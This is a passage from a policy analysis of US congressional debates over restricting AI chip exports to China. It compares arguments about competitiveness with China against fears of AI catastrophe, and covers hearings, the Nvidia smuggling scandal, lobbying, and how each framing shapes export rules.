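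Beall supported keeping chips from China and also feared that people could lose control of AI, but he did not use that fear to justify the restriction. He came closest when he warned that superintelligence could create incurable viruses or destroy electric grids, and said the danger was greatest if a hostile country developed it. One could argue from this that China should have fewer chips. He could also have proposed chip tracking as a way to verify an agreement, since Moolenaar had just recommended tracking for another purpose.

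Beall and Mast both described AI that helps build better AI, which Beall saw as a danger and Mast as a competitive advantage. The newsletter Nimitz Tech quotes Beall as saying that an AI system able to build its own successors would be "the very clear red line where the danger starts". Mast pointed out in January 2026 that AI helps to improve other AI, and concluded that "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead." If both are right, the country that leads in AI will be the first to reach the point Beall considers dangerous.

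Some at the June hearing wanted more caution, but Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, warned that the United States could fail if fear slowed it down enough for China to overtake it, or if it let China take its innovations and data. He used the US lead as a reason both to protect technology and to avoid slowing American developers. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* describes the hearing as a debate over that balance. The third witness was Jack Clark of Anthropic, which does connect chip controls with time for safety work.

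### Competition with China in earlier Senate hearings

Senators had discussed the dangers of AI before, at hearings about how to regulate American developers. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six of these hearings, which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The six hearings produced 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach picked out statements of one to six lines, grouped them into themes, and wrote notes on the beliefs the speakers shared.

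Industry witnesses often expressed the beliefs that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop its development, and that American companies are doing necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's values and interests. Leach calls the third belief AI nationalism, and senators adopted all three. One company head warned senators against copying China's regulations. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, asked them to weigh national security and the abuse of AI "against preserving the U.S. lead". Leach argues that such talk makes the industry harder to criticise and favours light regulation.

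Dally appealed to the American lead in 2023 to urge caution about restricting his industry, but in the 2026 chip hearings, Mast and Pottinger appealed to it to argue for restricting what Nvidia could sell. Nationalism therefore helps technology companies when a proposed rule would slow American development, but hurts them when the rule would stop a sale to China.

Leach's study is only indirect evidence about the chip debate. None of the six hearings was mainly about exports, and two concerned journalism and election deepfakes. All of them took place before the dispute over H200 sales.

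The method also limits the conclusions one can draw. Leach looked for beliefs that served the industry, did the coding alone, and illustrated each theme with representative quotations rather than counts. The paper gives the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another.

The study also cannot show that nationalism was more common than fear of catastrophe, because Leach does not treat that fear as a theme. Leach quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who worried that AI developers could "cause significant harm to the world", and reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal thought "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away. Leach uses both remarks to illustrate the belief that AI is inevitable.

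### Warren and Scott on 3 December 2026

Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, raised AI regulation and chip controls together when Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified in December 2026. She said that "we need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and promised to fight for this in the next Congress. She then said that, whatever people thought of AI regulation, she had never met an American who wanted to let "the Chinese military use America's own AI technology against us" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

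These are two separate arguments, and the one about AI development proposes a remedy without stating a harm. Warren's opening remarks on AI development are too brief to classify under either catastrophic risk or competitiveness. She may fear a catastrophe, but people also want to restrain AI for other reasons. At the June 2025 hearing, for example, the Democrat Ro Khanna worried that AI would make people "unemployable".

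Her argument about chips is that they would strengthen the Chinese military. She also blamed Huang and "his friends in the Trump administration", who she said stood to make money from the sales. She would not have this military concern if the chips went to a British laboratory, but she would still want to restrain AI development.

Warren kept the two arguments separate when she asked her colleagues to support the controls "no matter your view of AI regulation generally". This makes sense politically, because a Republican who opposes AI regulation can still agree with her about chips. Amodei joins the arguments when he says that keeping chips from China would let American developers slow down without falling behind. By not doing the same, Warren gives up her best answer to anyone who says that restraining American developers would give China the lead.

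Tim Scott, the Republican chair, had just described the stakes differently, saying that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence". He meant which country would have the strongest AI, not whether people could control the AI itself. He said American sovereignty and dominance "for generations to come" were at stake, and he rejected both losing the race and staying out of it.

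Scott describes a race with only a winner and a loser, which leaves out the possibility that the United States wins and then loses control of the AI it has built. His framing also conflicts with Warren's wish to restrain development, since a country that must not lose will find it hard to slow down.

Yet Scott and Warren agreed about chips. Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Taken literally, this would also end licensed H200 sales, but he had just been talking about smuggling and remote access and may have meant only those.

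| Speaker | What harm? | Who causes it? | What part do chips play? | What remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mast, January 2026 | The United States loses its military and commercial lead | The Chinese state and its companies | They would let Chinese developers overtake | Congressional review of sales |
| Pottinger, January 2026 | China gets better weapons and a larger share of the AI market | The Chinese state | They are what China lacks most | Reverse the H200 decision and tighten allied controls |
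| Finer, January 2026 | China gains economic and military power | The Chinese government | They give the United States its main remaining advantage | Strengthen the controls and refuse to trade them away |
| Cass, January 2026 | American power declines and American buyers go short | China, with help from executives who want quick profits | They are a scarce source of national power | Congress sets export policy |
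| Alperovitch, April 2026 | The United States arms an enemy | China | They are like rockets in the moon race | Hold the line and close loopholes |
| Beall's first race, June 2025 | China gains an economic and military edge | The Chinese state | Smuggled chips help it compete | Protect American technology |
| Beall's second race, June 2025 | People lose control of superintelligence | Any country that builds it | None stated | Testing and narrow talks with China |
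| Scott, December 2026 | The United States loses its sovereignty and dominance | China, and companies that put profit first | Diverted chips speed up Chinese developers | Stop the chips and hold companies to the law |
| Warren on chips, December 2026 | The Chinese military uses American technology against the United States | The Chinese military, Nvidia and the Trump administration | They strengthen the Chinese military | Keep them from the Chinese military |
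| Warren on AI development, December 2026 | None stated | Developers, by implication | None stated | Restrain development |

### Smuggling, espionage and profit

Senators spent much of the December hearing asking whether Nvidia had broken the law, rather than discussing China's growing power or the dangers of AI. Their argument was roughly that the law forbids certain sales, the chips reached China anyway, and Nvidia ignored the signs because the business was profitable. They concluded that the government should punish any wrongdoing and supervise the company more closely.

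The objection to a company evading export law doesn't depend on what the chips can do, and it would also apply to jet engines. Someone could make it even if they thought that AI is overrated and that China's rise is harmless.

Members had been making this argument all year. In February, Bill Huizenga, a Republican, opened a hearing on enforcement by citing a Reuters report that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwells (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks*, 2026). The select committee called its April hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". There, Moolenaar called chip smuggling "a pervasive threat facing law enforcement" (Rosen, *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up*, 2026). A witness, Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, described an "illicit campaign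 to acquire American AI capabilities".

Espionage and smuggling need different remedies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American intelligence agencies should do more to protect AI companies from foreign spies. An export licence can't stop an employee from copying a model or a chip design, but counter-intelligence can help. People who fear misuse would want it too, because thieves may remove a stolen model's safeguards.

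The argument Warren and Scott shared most openly was about profit. "Profit will never come before patriotism", Scott said. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* quotes Warren as telling Huang that he did not care about Americans' safety "as long as you are making money". A profit motive does not make a sale harmful, so a speaker still has to explain what is wrong with the sale. At this hearing it was enough that smuggling is illegal, because nobody defends it.

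The smuggling argument is easy to agree with, but it doesn't show which exports should be illegal. What counts as smuggling depends on what Congress bans, so an H200 shipment that is lawful today would become a crime if Congress banned the chip. The argument supports better enforcement, including the tracking in the Chip Security Act, much more than it supports the limits in AI OVERWATCH on sales that the administration has openly approved. Opponents of those limits could argue that legal sales would leave smugglers with fewer customers.

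Speakers often add one of the other arguments to fill this gap. After Nvidia's lawyer testified on 2 December, Moolenaar said that the company's "pattern of disregard for national security" had "endangered America's lead in the AI race", according to KIOS. He began with Nvidia's conduct but used the competitiveness argument to explain why it mattered.

### The Huang affair and its effect on policy

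The scandal concerns Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that bought Nvidia's chips. American officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026). China denies the allegations, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. Jensen Huang says he did not think she was a spy and does not believe he gave her sensitive information. The Justice Department is investigating Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing, for possible chip smuggling.

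Huang declined to testify to the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, according to the committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang's Declination to Testify* (2026). He resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied for his return. He testified to Congress twice in the first week of December.

The important question for chip policy is what Nvidia knew about its customer Megaspeed. The Justice and Commerce Departments say that Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. Five months later, Huang told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Warren accused him of lying. Huang replied that he had told the truth and that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips.

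CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports Huang's explanation that Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed because some Megaspeed employees had not wanted Nvidia's staff to examine their systems. He told senators that he could not recall when he had learned of the ban. Nvidia's decision to cut off a large customer that resisted inspection makes Huang's public confidence hard to justify, though it does not prove that Megaspeed was smuggling.

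Export licences rely heavily on what exporters certify about their buyers. If Nvidia's chief executive did not know why the company had cut off a customer under government investigation, officials have less reason to trust its certifications. After the lawyer's testimony, Mast said Nvidia probably had the compliance controls of a company that made chips for video games.

Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that Huang now accepts that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but blames companies "down the road from our customers' customers' customers". If he is right, Nvidia could check every direct buyer honestly and still miss most of the smuggling. That is a good argument for tracking chips after they are sold.

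Nvidia has promised to hire a chief compliance officer who will report to both Huang and the board. The officer could tell the board about problems directly but would still answer partly to Huang, whose judgement is in question.

Huang continued to argue for selling in China after the scandal. *Nvidia CEO draws GOP rebuke after 12-hour grilling* (Curi, 2026) reports that he again warned, in his written statement to the House, that shutting out American suppliers could help Huawei. He also acknowledged that national security had to determine which sales the government permitted. Even members who think he was careless, or worse, still have to address his claim about Huawei on its merits.

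Congress is also asking whether the administration was too close to the company it regulates. Huang testified that the White House had asked Nvidia to donate to its new ballroom and had given him guidance about his testimony. He said he did not believe Trump expected anything in return for helping him get his job back.

The Banking Committee wants to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 17 December about how his department has handled the controls. CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that senators authorised a subpoena in case he did not appear, although Lutnick said he would. Gregory Meeks plans more public hearings when Democrats take control in January, and wants to hear from Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Nvidia's directors.

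## Who promotes each framing and how opponents describe it

Most of the lobbying over chip controls comes from a few groups. China hawks in both parties, who see Beijing as the main threat to the United States, want tighter controls. So do Anthropic and several AI safety organisations. Nvidia leads the opposition, and since mid-2025 the White House has usually sided with the company on sales to China.

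| Group | Main public argument | What it could gain |
|---|---|---|
| China hawks in Congress | Chips would strengthen China's army and economy | Power over sales that the executive now controls |
| AI safety organisations | Some argue from extinction, others from American leadership | Influence over AI policy |
| Anthropic | A lead over China protects democracies and allows time for safety | Weaker Chinese competitors, and perhaps more chips for itself |
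| Other large developers | The United States must beat China, so the government should help them build | Public money and fewer rules |
| Nvidia | The United States wins when the world runs on American chips | Billions of dollars in sales |
| Trump White House | China will build fewer of its own chips if it depends on American ones | Tariff revenue and something to trade with Beijing |

These interests do not always predict what a company does. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that represents Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, has resisted stronger controls. But Microsoft endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act, as Tyler Johnston noted in Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*. Microsoft had a commercial reason to differ from its trade group, because it buys Nvidia's chips and the bill would make it easier for American cloud companies to use them in friendly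 countries.

### How the race story spread

Nearly all these groups say that the United States is in a race with China. *When the Chips Are Down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, examines who spread that story. One of the four based a Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, on the paper. The article compares technology companies' advertisements, testimony and policy papers with the contracts and rules they were seeking, and also draws on interviews with China specialists.

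The competitiveness framing took hold in 2017, after the Chinese government published its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and companies soon began using it. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the armed forces, cited China when they asked for a larger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large defence contracts.

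OpenAI also invoked competition with China early on. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its request for looser copyright rules.

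In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, recommended tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The publication Transformer, drawing on a WIRED report, traces the October 2022 controls to a few officials who had overlapped at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at Oxford. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, helped fund CSET, RAND and a programme that placed AI fellows in Congress and federal agencies.

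People who feared catastrophe helped shape the controls, but it is hard to say how much that fear mattered in 2022. Transformer says that senior Biden officials became much more concerned about AGI after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the first controls. Some then believed that AGI was close and that the first country to build it would dominate the others for good. Their concern may better explain why the administration kept tightening the controls than why it introduced them.

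Trump's advisers, like the Biden administration, described AI as a race with China, but they defined winning differently. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Someone who agrees with him has less reason to keep chips from China for a few decisive years, and more reason to measure the race by market share, as David Sacks did. The disagreement over whether AGI is near therefore explains much of how two administrations could use the race to justify opposite policies.

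Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported in June that Trump's allies were split over whether security concerns outweigh the need to keep American AI companies ahead. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, warned that restricting access to the most advanced American models would undercut Trump's strategy.

Technology companies promoted the race story, but they may not have been its main source. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, a review of the academic and policy literature by He and Heeks, found that officials and policy commentators had largely driven a closely related story because they saw military uses for AI. Transformer's own history of the race story includes a Chinese government plan, a US defence secretary and a federal commission. A speaker at Brookings doubted that the race motivates most American policy, and thought politicians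 mostly use it to justify decisions they have already made. If so, the companies gave many officials a convenient justification for what they already wanted to do.

Transformer also argues that the story is wrong about China. AI+, the most comprehensive statement of Chinese AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and Beijing has not pooled the country's compute in one project. This is a good objection to people who want controls because they believe China is racing to build AGI, but not to hawks who worry about China's military and economy.

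The story may still have done harm in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, attended a conference in Shanghai in 2025, just as the Trump administration published its AI plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

### Whether speakers change their argument with their audience

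The best evidence of a gap between public and private arguments comes from the Biden administration. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two Axios reporters, who wrote that the president's senior staff did talk about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but said in private that every move was meant to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". The reporters were paraphrasing conversations with unnamed officials. The aim was not much of a secret, since Jake Sullivan said openly that the AI Diffusion Rule would preserve American leadership.

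Some hawks have started to mention the dangers of AI itself. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that America "must win the AI race with China" and that Anthropic's Mythos model had shown both the risks and the opportunities of advanced AI in areas such as cyber. He cited these points and reports of chip smuggling to argue for clearer strategy, stronger rules and tighter enforcement.

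Dario Amodei seems to bring the same requests to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reports that his requests to lawmakers included an AI transparency law, an end to exports of advanced chips to China, and higher taxes on very rich AI executives. He met senators of both parties on 10 February 2026, and afterward they talked about different things. Elizabeth Warren mentioned chips and AI safety. The Republican Mike Rounds said that Amodei and Jensen Huang disagreed about chip sales but shared the goal of American leadership. Thom Tillis, also a Republican, talked about state AI laws. Amodei may have stressed different points in each meeting, or the senators may have repeated whatever interested them most.

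Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, has relied on competitiveness arguments in its chip lobbying. Before the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted on AI OVERWATCH, ARI gave Republican members a fact sheet. In it, according to Axios, ARI cited China's admission that it could not beat the United States in AI without better chips, and said the bill would advance Trump's AI plan by speeding up exports to allies.

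ARI's public statements about chips are much like what it tells Republicans, which weakens the case that it hides its real concerns from them. When the GAIN AI Act entered the defence bill in September 2025, ARI's president, Brad Carson, said that "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. cannot use" for research and growth (Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill* (2025)). Neither statement explains why ARI chose this argument. It may think that competitiveness persuades Congress, believe the argument, or have defended each bill on the bill's own terms. Other safety groups have chosen differently, including MIRI, which argues openly from the risk of human extinction.

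The evidence of deliberate targeting is better on the industry's side, though it concerns support for American AI in general, not chips. Build American AI, an advocacy group, paid Instagram influencers to promote the industry. One told her 412,000 followers that investing in American AI would help the country lead in "innovation and job creation". She labelled the post as an advertisement but did not name the sponsor. Tech Oversight (2026) reproduces a WIRED article that quotes the group's briefing document. After recruiting left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle, the group planned to approach left-leaning political commentators, business leaders and men.

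Nvidia has adjusted its tone to suit whoever holds power. In January 2025, a week before Trump returned to office, the company attacked the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule and credited Trump's first administration with laying the foundation for American success in AI. By September, it was accusing its critics of trying to overturn Trump's AI plan.

When the administration asked for public comments on AI strategy in March 2025, no major technology company suggested that China should get the leading American AI hardware, according to Phenomenal World (2025). By December, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was saying that his company should offer China the most competitive chips it could. He may have wanted this all along and waited until it was safe to say so.

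Samm Sacks told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This is one expert's impression, and there seems to be no published poll or experiment comparing how warnings about the race with China and warnings about catastrophe affect support for chip controls.

### "Doomers" and effective altruists

Opponents of the controls often call supporters "doomers", a pejorative for people who expect AI to end in disaster. They also link supporters to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Some of its members have made AI risk their priority.

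In September 2025, days after senators added the GAIN AI Act to the defence bill, Nvidia called the AI Diffusion Rule "a self-defeating policy, based on doomer science fiction". Tom's Hardware put the phrase in a headline about GAIN, but Nvidia was describing the older rule. In a separate statement that week, Nvidia said GAIN might have "good intentions" but was "just another variation of the AI Diffusion Rule" (Tom's Hardware (2025)). Readers of both statements would connect GAIN with doomers, although Nvidia did not explicitly make that connection.

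The label is a poor fit for both the GAIN AI Act and the AI Diffusion Rule. The act's supporters wanted American companies to get chips first, an aim unrelated to the end of the world. BIS's reasons for the rule included misuse of AI but not loss of control over it, which is the danger that sounds most like science fiction.

White House officials used similar language about AI regulation. Krishnan said the "EA" (effective altruism) and AI safety lobby had traditionally been allied with the left and was angry about losing influence (Fortune, 2025). In the same month, Sacks accused Jack Clark of Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company gets the government to write rules that suit it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the accusation was convenient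 for the White House and that the fears of Anthropic's leaders were sincere.

These labels are partly true, because people and foundations concerned with AI catastrophe did influence chip policy. But the labels draw attention to who supports a bill, and a Republican can want to keep chips from the Chinese army regardless of what effective altruists think about extinction. The labels are probably most effective with undecided members of Congress who want to know which side their party is on.

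### The January 2026 campaign against AI OVERWATCH

On 15 January 2026, six days before the committee vote, about a dozen conservative accounts on X began attacking the AI OVERWATCH Act, which had attracted little public attention until then. They included the activist Laura Loomer, with 1.8 million followers, and Brad Parscale, a former manager of Trump's campaign. All the posts that Model Republic collected appeared within about 27 hours.

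Johnston compared their wording and found that eight accounts wrote about winning or losing the AI race, and seven said that the bill would "strip" Trump of his power. Two used the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners". Two misspelled the bill's name in the same way, with a lowercase L instead of a capital I in "AI".

That typing error is good evidence that at least some of the posts had a common source, but weaker evidence that anyone paid for them, because allies also share talking points for free. Johnston found that six of the accounts had documented or apparent ties to earlier campaigns by Influenceable, a firm that pays conservatives to post, but said he did not know whether it had organised this one. The Daily Caller News Foundation (2026) also reported that there was no direct evidence of payment. Nvidia and Influenceable did not answer Johnston's questions.

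A month later, Johnston had more reason to suspect a professional campaign. *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* describes a cluster of right-wing accounts that attacked a Florida bill on data centres with similar wording, again within 27 hours.

Several of the posts were wrong about the bill. One claimed that many Democrats sponsored it, but every sponsor at the time was a Republican. Loomer called it "pro-China sabotage disguised as oversight", and warned that a Democratic House under Hakeem Jeffries could approve chip sales to China. The bill would let Congress block sales but not approve them, and Jeffries could not block a sale alone. The posts were right that the bill would reduce the president's freedom to decide on sales, and a Democratic majority may now be the first to use the power to block them.

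Sacks reposted one of the attacks, which blamed "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff, with the comment "Correct". Model Republic acknowledges that he may have been agreeing only with the attack's argument about presidential power. Huang had opposed the bill earlier that month, arguing that the Commerce Department already handled export controls and that "one source in the government to enforce laws I think is plenty".

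The campaign seems to have failed to persuade the committee, which approved the bill by a huge margin. At the committee meeting, Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, complained of "immense amounts of lies and half-truths" from influencers working for foreign governments and corporate lobbyists. Axios does not report that he gave any evidence for this. Like ARI, he defended the bill as a way to carry out Trump's plan.

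Mast, the bill's sponsor, responded to the posts by writing to Huang on X that "you and your paid minions" were fighting to sell chips to "Chinese military companies like Alibaba and Tencent". He also called Nvidia a "woke DEI company". Both sides tried to persuade Republicans that their opponents were really on the left, and each accused the other of helping China.

### The charge that Nvidia puts profit before security

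Mast's more serious charge was that Nvidia would arm China for money. Nvidia does have a large financial interest in the outcome, and it began lobbying in earnest only recently. Fortune reported in January 2025 that the company had often left advocacy to trade associations and that Huang had mostly kept out of politics. A later Legis1 profile lists five in-house lobbyists and at least three outside firms. One of the five had worked for the House for more than 12 years, and two had previously represented Intel.

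Nvidia also had help from the administration. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported in November that Sacks was leading an effort to keep GAIN out of the defence bill, and that the White House legislative affairs office had joined him. The White House had its own reasons to oppose a condition on exports, so this does not show that Nvidia was directing the effort.

Nvidia answers that its commercial success benefits the country, partly because its sales abroad expand the market for other American companies. Huang adds that he supports export controls in general.

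This answer would be more convincing if Nvidia had supported a limit that cost it a large sale. Nvidia stopped shipping H200s in November 2026 without explanation, but that hardly counts as such support, because Beijing was already holding back many of those chips.

### Why interests do not settle the argument

Nvidia would profit from sales to China whether or not a ban would strengthen Huawei. This financial interest is a reason to check its claims against other evidence, such as Huawei's production, but does not make the claims false. The same applies to Anthropic, which says Chinese developers take fewer safety precautions and also competes with them.

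Almost anyone who knows enough to influence chip policy also has something to gain from it. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, calls the idea of an arms race a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government support. Critics have interests too. Transformer names Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, among the groups that influenced Biden's policy, and discloses that the foundation is its main funder. A reader who dismissed every source with an interest would also have to dismiss Transformer's article about that influence.

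People's beliefs can also come before their financial interest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that the free world's survival depended on reaching AGI before China. He then started an investment fund, now reportedly worth more than $1.5 billion, that buys shares in energy, chip and data centre companies. He might have written the essay to promote the fund, but someone who sincerely believed its argument would probably have made the same investments.

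A position is better evidence of sincerity when it goes against the speaker's interests. Amodei's request for a ban on chip sales to China is weak evidence, since the ban would mainly hurt his competitors. His requests for a transparency law that would bind Anthropic and for higher taxes on people like himself are stronger evidence. They make it less likely that his warnings of danger are only a commercial tactic, though he could be sincere and still be wrong about chips.

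## Where the two framings call for different rules

Fear of the Chinese army and fear of a runaway AI system are both reasons to keep Blackwell chips from China, so a senator can vote to do so without deciding which danger is greater. The two fears support different votes when the buyer is Saudi or British, when China offers something in return, or when the dangerous developer is American.

### Which countries and developers a rule covers

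The competitiveness framing calls for rules about China and about any country through which chips or computing power might reach it. The November 2026 rule on remote access follows this approach. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule's limit applies to the total computing power that linked data centres provide to a Chinese company, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites. A foreign data centre that later starts serving such a company needs permission for the chips it already has. Operators therefore have to find out who owns their customers, but not what the customers are training.

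The rule's exemption for American companies also fits this framing, since a Malaysian developer would normally need a licence for chips that an American developer could get without one.

Someone who fears catastrophe would want to know about the training run, regardless of who the customer was. The bill that comes closest to this is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres in the United States until Congress had passed a set of laws, including one that would make the federal government review AI products before release, partly to protect "the future of humanity". It would also ban exports of hardware for AI data centres to every country without comparable laws, applying the same test to Britain as to China.

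The findings of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act include a warning from AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that AI has a 10 to 20 percent chance of wiping people out. The sponsors say the bill's export ban would stop a race to be first to "build an AI that destroys the planet" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Fear of catastrophe is only one of their reasons, since they also want to protect jobs and the climate and hold down electricity bills. But the bill shows that members of Congress can use this fear to justify a chip control, though the sponsors of the main chip bills have not.

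A moratorium on data center production has very little support. VTDigger's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to halt data center production* (2026) says the idea is nearly impossible to sell in Congress, where critics in both parties say it would disarm the United States. By contrast, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Esposito and Sergi's *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (2026).

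### Whether the limit moves with the gap

The January 2026 rule lets Nvidia ship up to half as many H200s to China as it sells to American customers, so the Chinese allowance grows with American sales. President Trump has suggested a similar approach to Blackwells. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), he said in November that China might be able to buy them in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced chips.

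A limit that rises as American chips improve suits people whose main fear is that China will overtake the United States. Suppose that the best chip doubles in power every two years and China may always buy the best one from two years earlier. American chips would stay twice as powerful, but China's would keep improving. A Chinese developer with enough of them could build a model as dangerous as any American one about two years later. For someone who fears an engineered pandemic, a model that can design the pathogen is just as dangerous even if the United States has a better one.

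The November rule sets a fixed compute threshold, equal to about 750 H100s. If those chips ran at 40% of their rated speed for 100 days, they would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is more than MIRI's draft treaty would allow for any training run, but only about a fortieth of the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. So the threshold is low enough to interest someone who fears catastrophe. But it applies only to companies from China and other embargoed countries, so American developers can use as much compute as they like.

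A limit meant to prevent catastrophe would also have to fall as algorithms improved, even if China were dropping further behind.

### What a lead is for and when controls end

In both framings, a lead gives the United States time, but for different purposes. Esposito and Sergi doubt that the United States can keep the best chips from China indefinitely. They want a lead long enough for American companies, institutions and alliances to build advantages that depend less on any single technology. The United States could do this while developing AI as fast as possible, but Amodei's plan requires American developers to slow down at some point and let China catch up a little.

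The two aims also suggest different ways to end the controls. If the aim is to stay ahead, a control on a particular chip loses its purpose when the chip is obsolete or China can make an equally good one. A time limit is a reasonable way to allow for this. The AI OVERWATCH Act's ban on Blackwell sales would last at least 18 months, and the SAFE Chips Act would keep existing restrictions in place for 30 months.

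If export controls are meant to prevent a catastrophe, they have no obvious end date. They should end when developers can reliably control their AI systems, or when governments have a verified agreement that prevents catastrophe more effectively. Either could take decades, so controls that began as temporary might become permanent.

### Licences that bring in money

According to Khawam, American officials before 2025 held that national security controls were not negotiable. The Trump administration treated its H20 ban as a tool of trade policy by reversing it within months. It also put a price on H200 exports to China, a 25% tariff charged when the chips pass through the United States. Trump said the country was "getting 25% of the chips, in terms of the dollar value".

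The security conditions in the January rule apply in addition to the payment. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in February that Nvidia "must live with" them. But the payment does nothing to address the military concern, because an H200 is just as useful to a missile designer whether or not the Treasury takes a share of the sale. It might even make bad approvals more likely, because the government would lose revenue by refusing licences. Huang once estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion a year, and a quarter of that would be $12.5 billion.

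The tariff also fits poorly with the commercial argument for sales. If the aim is to keep Chinese developers using American chips, it makes little sense to raise the price of those chips unnecessarily. Khawam adds that Beijing is reluctant to pay a tariff to its main adversary. Someone who thinks the H200 is harmless may still see the revenue as a bonus.

Economists often recommend taxing something harmful, such as pollution, because the tax discourages it and can help to pay for the damage. This doesn't work for a catastrophe that money could not repair, so people who fear one have little reason to allow the sale of a dangerous chip in exchange for money. Some might accept safety concessions instead, such as inspections of Chinese data centres. Hawks could object to that trade as strongly as to the tariff, since the Chinese army might still benefit from the chips.

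The payment may also be illegal. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the government charges a tariff when the chips arrive instead of a fee when they leave. Khawam says critics have questioned the tariff's legality, and Esposito and Sergi write that no statute authorizes the arrangement. They do not explain why, and several laws let the president impose tariffs, so their claim needs more support.

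Members of both parties have objected to the way the administration handles these sales. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump during Xi's September visit to Washington. Elizabeth Warren and the Republican Jim Banks have demanded a national security review of Nvidia's Chinese licences, according to a commentary in The Business Times. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, a president could still approve H200 sales and collect the tariff unless Congress overrode his veto. The commentary therefore overstates the pending bills' effect on the H200 when it says they would create a law that a future president "could not trade away over dinner".

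### Large exports to the Gulf

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both want large data centres with American chips. Suppose a state-backed company in one of them asked to buy 200,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

A China hawk would mainly want to know whether the chips would stay where they were sent and whether Chinese companies could rent them. The hawk might approve the sale if the buyer could give good assurances on both points. Someone who wanted to spread American technology would be even more in favour, since the buyer might otherwise fill the data centre with Huawei chips. The scarcity argument counts against the sale, because an American company might want the same 200,000 chips.

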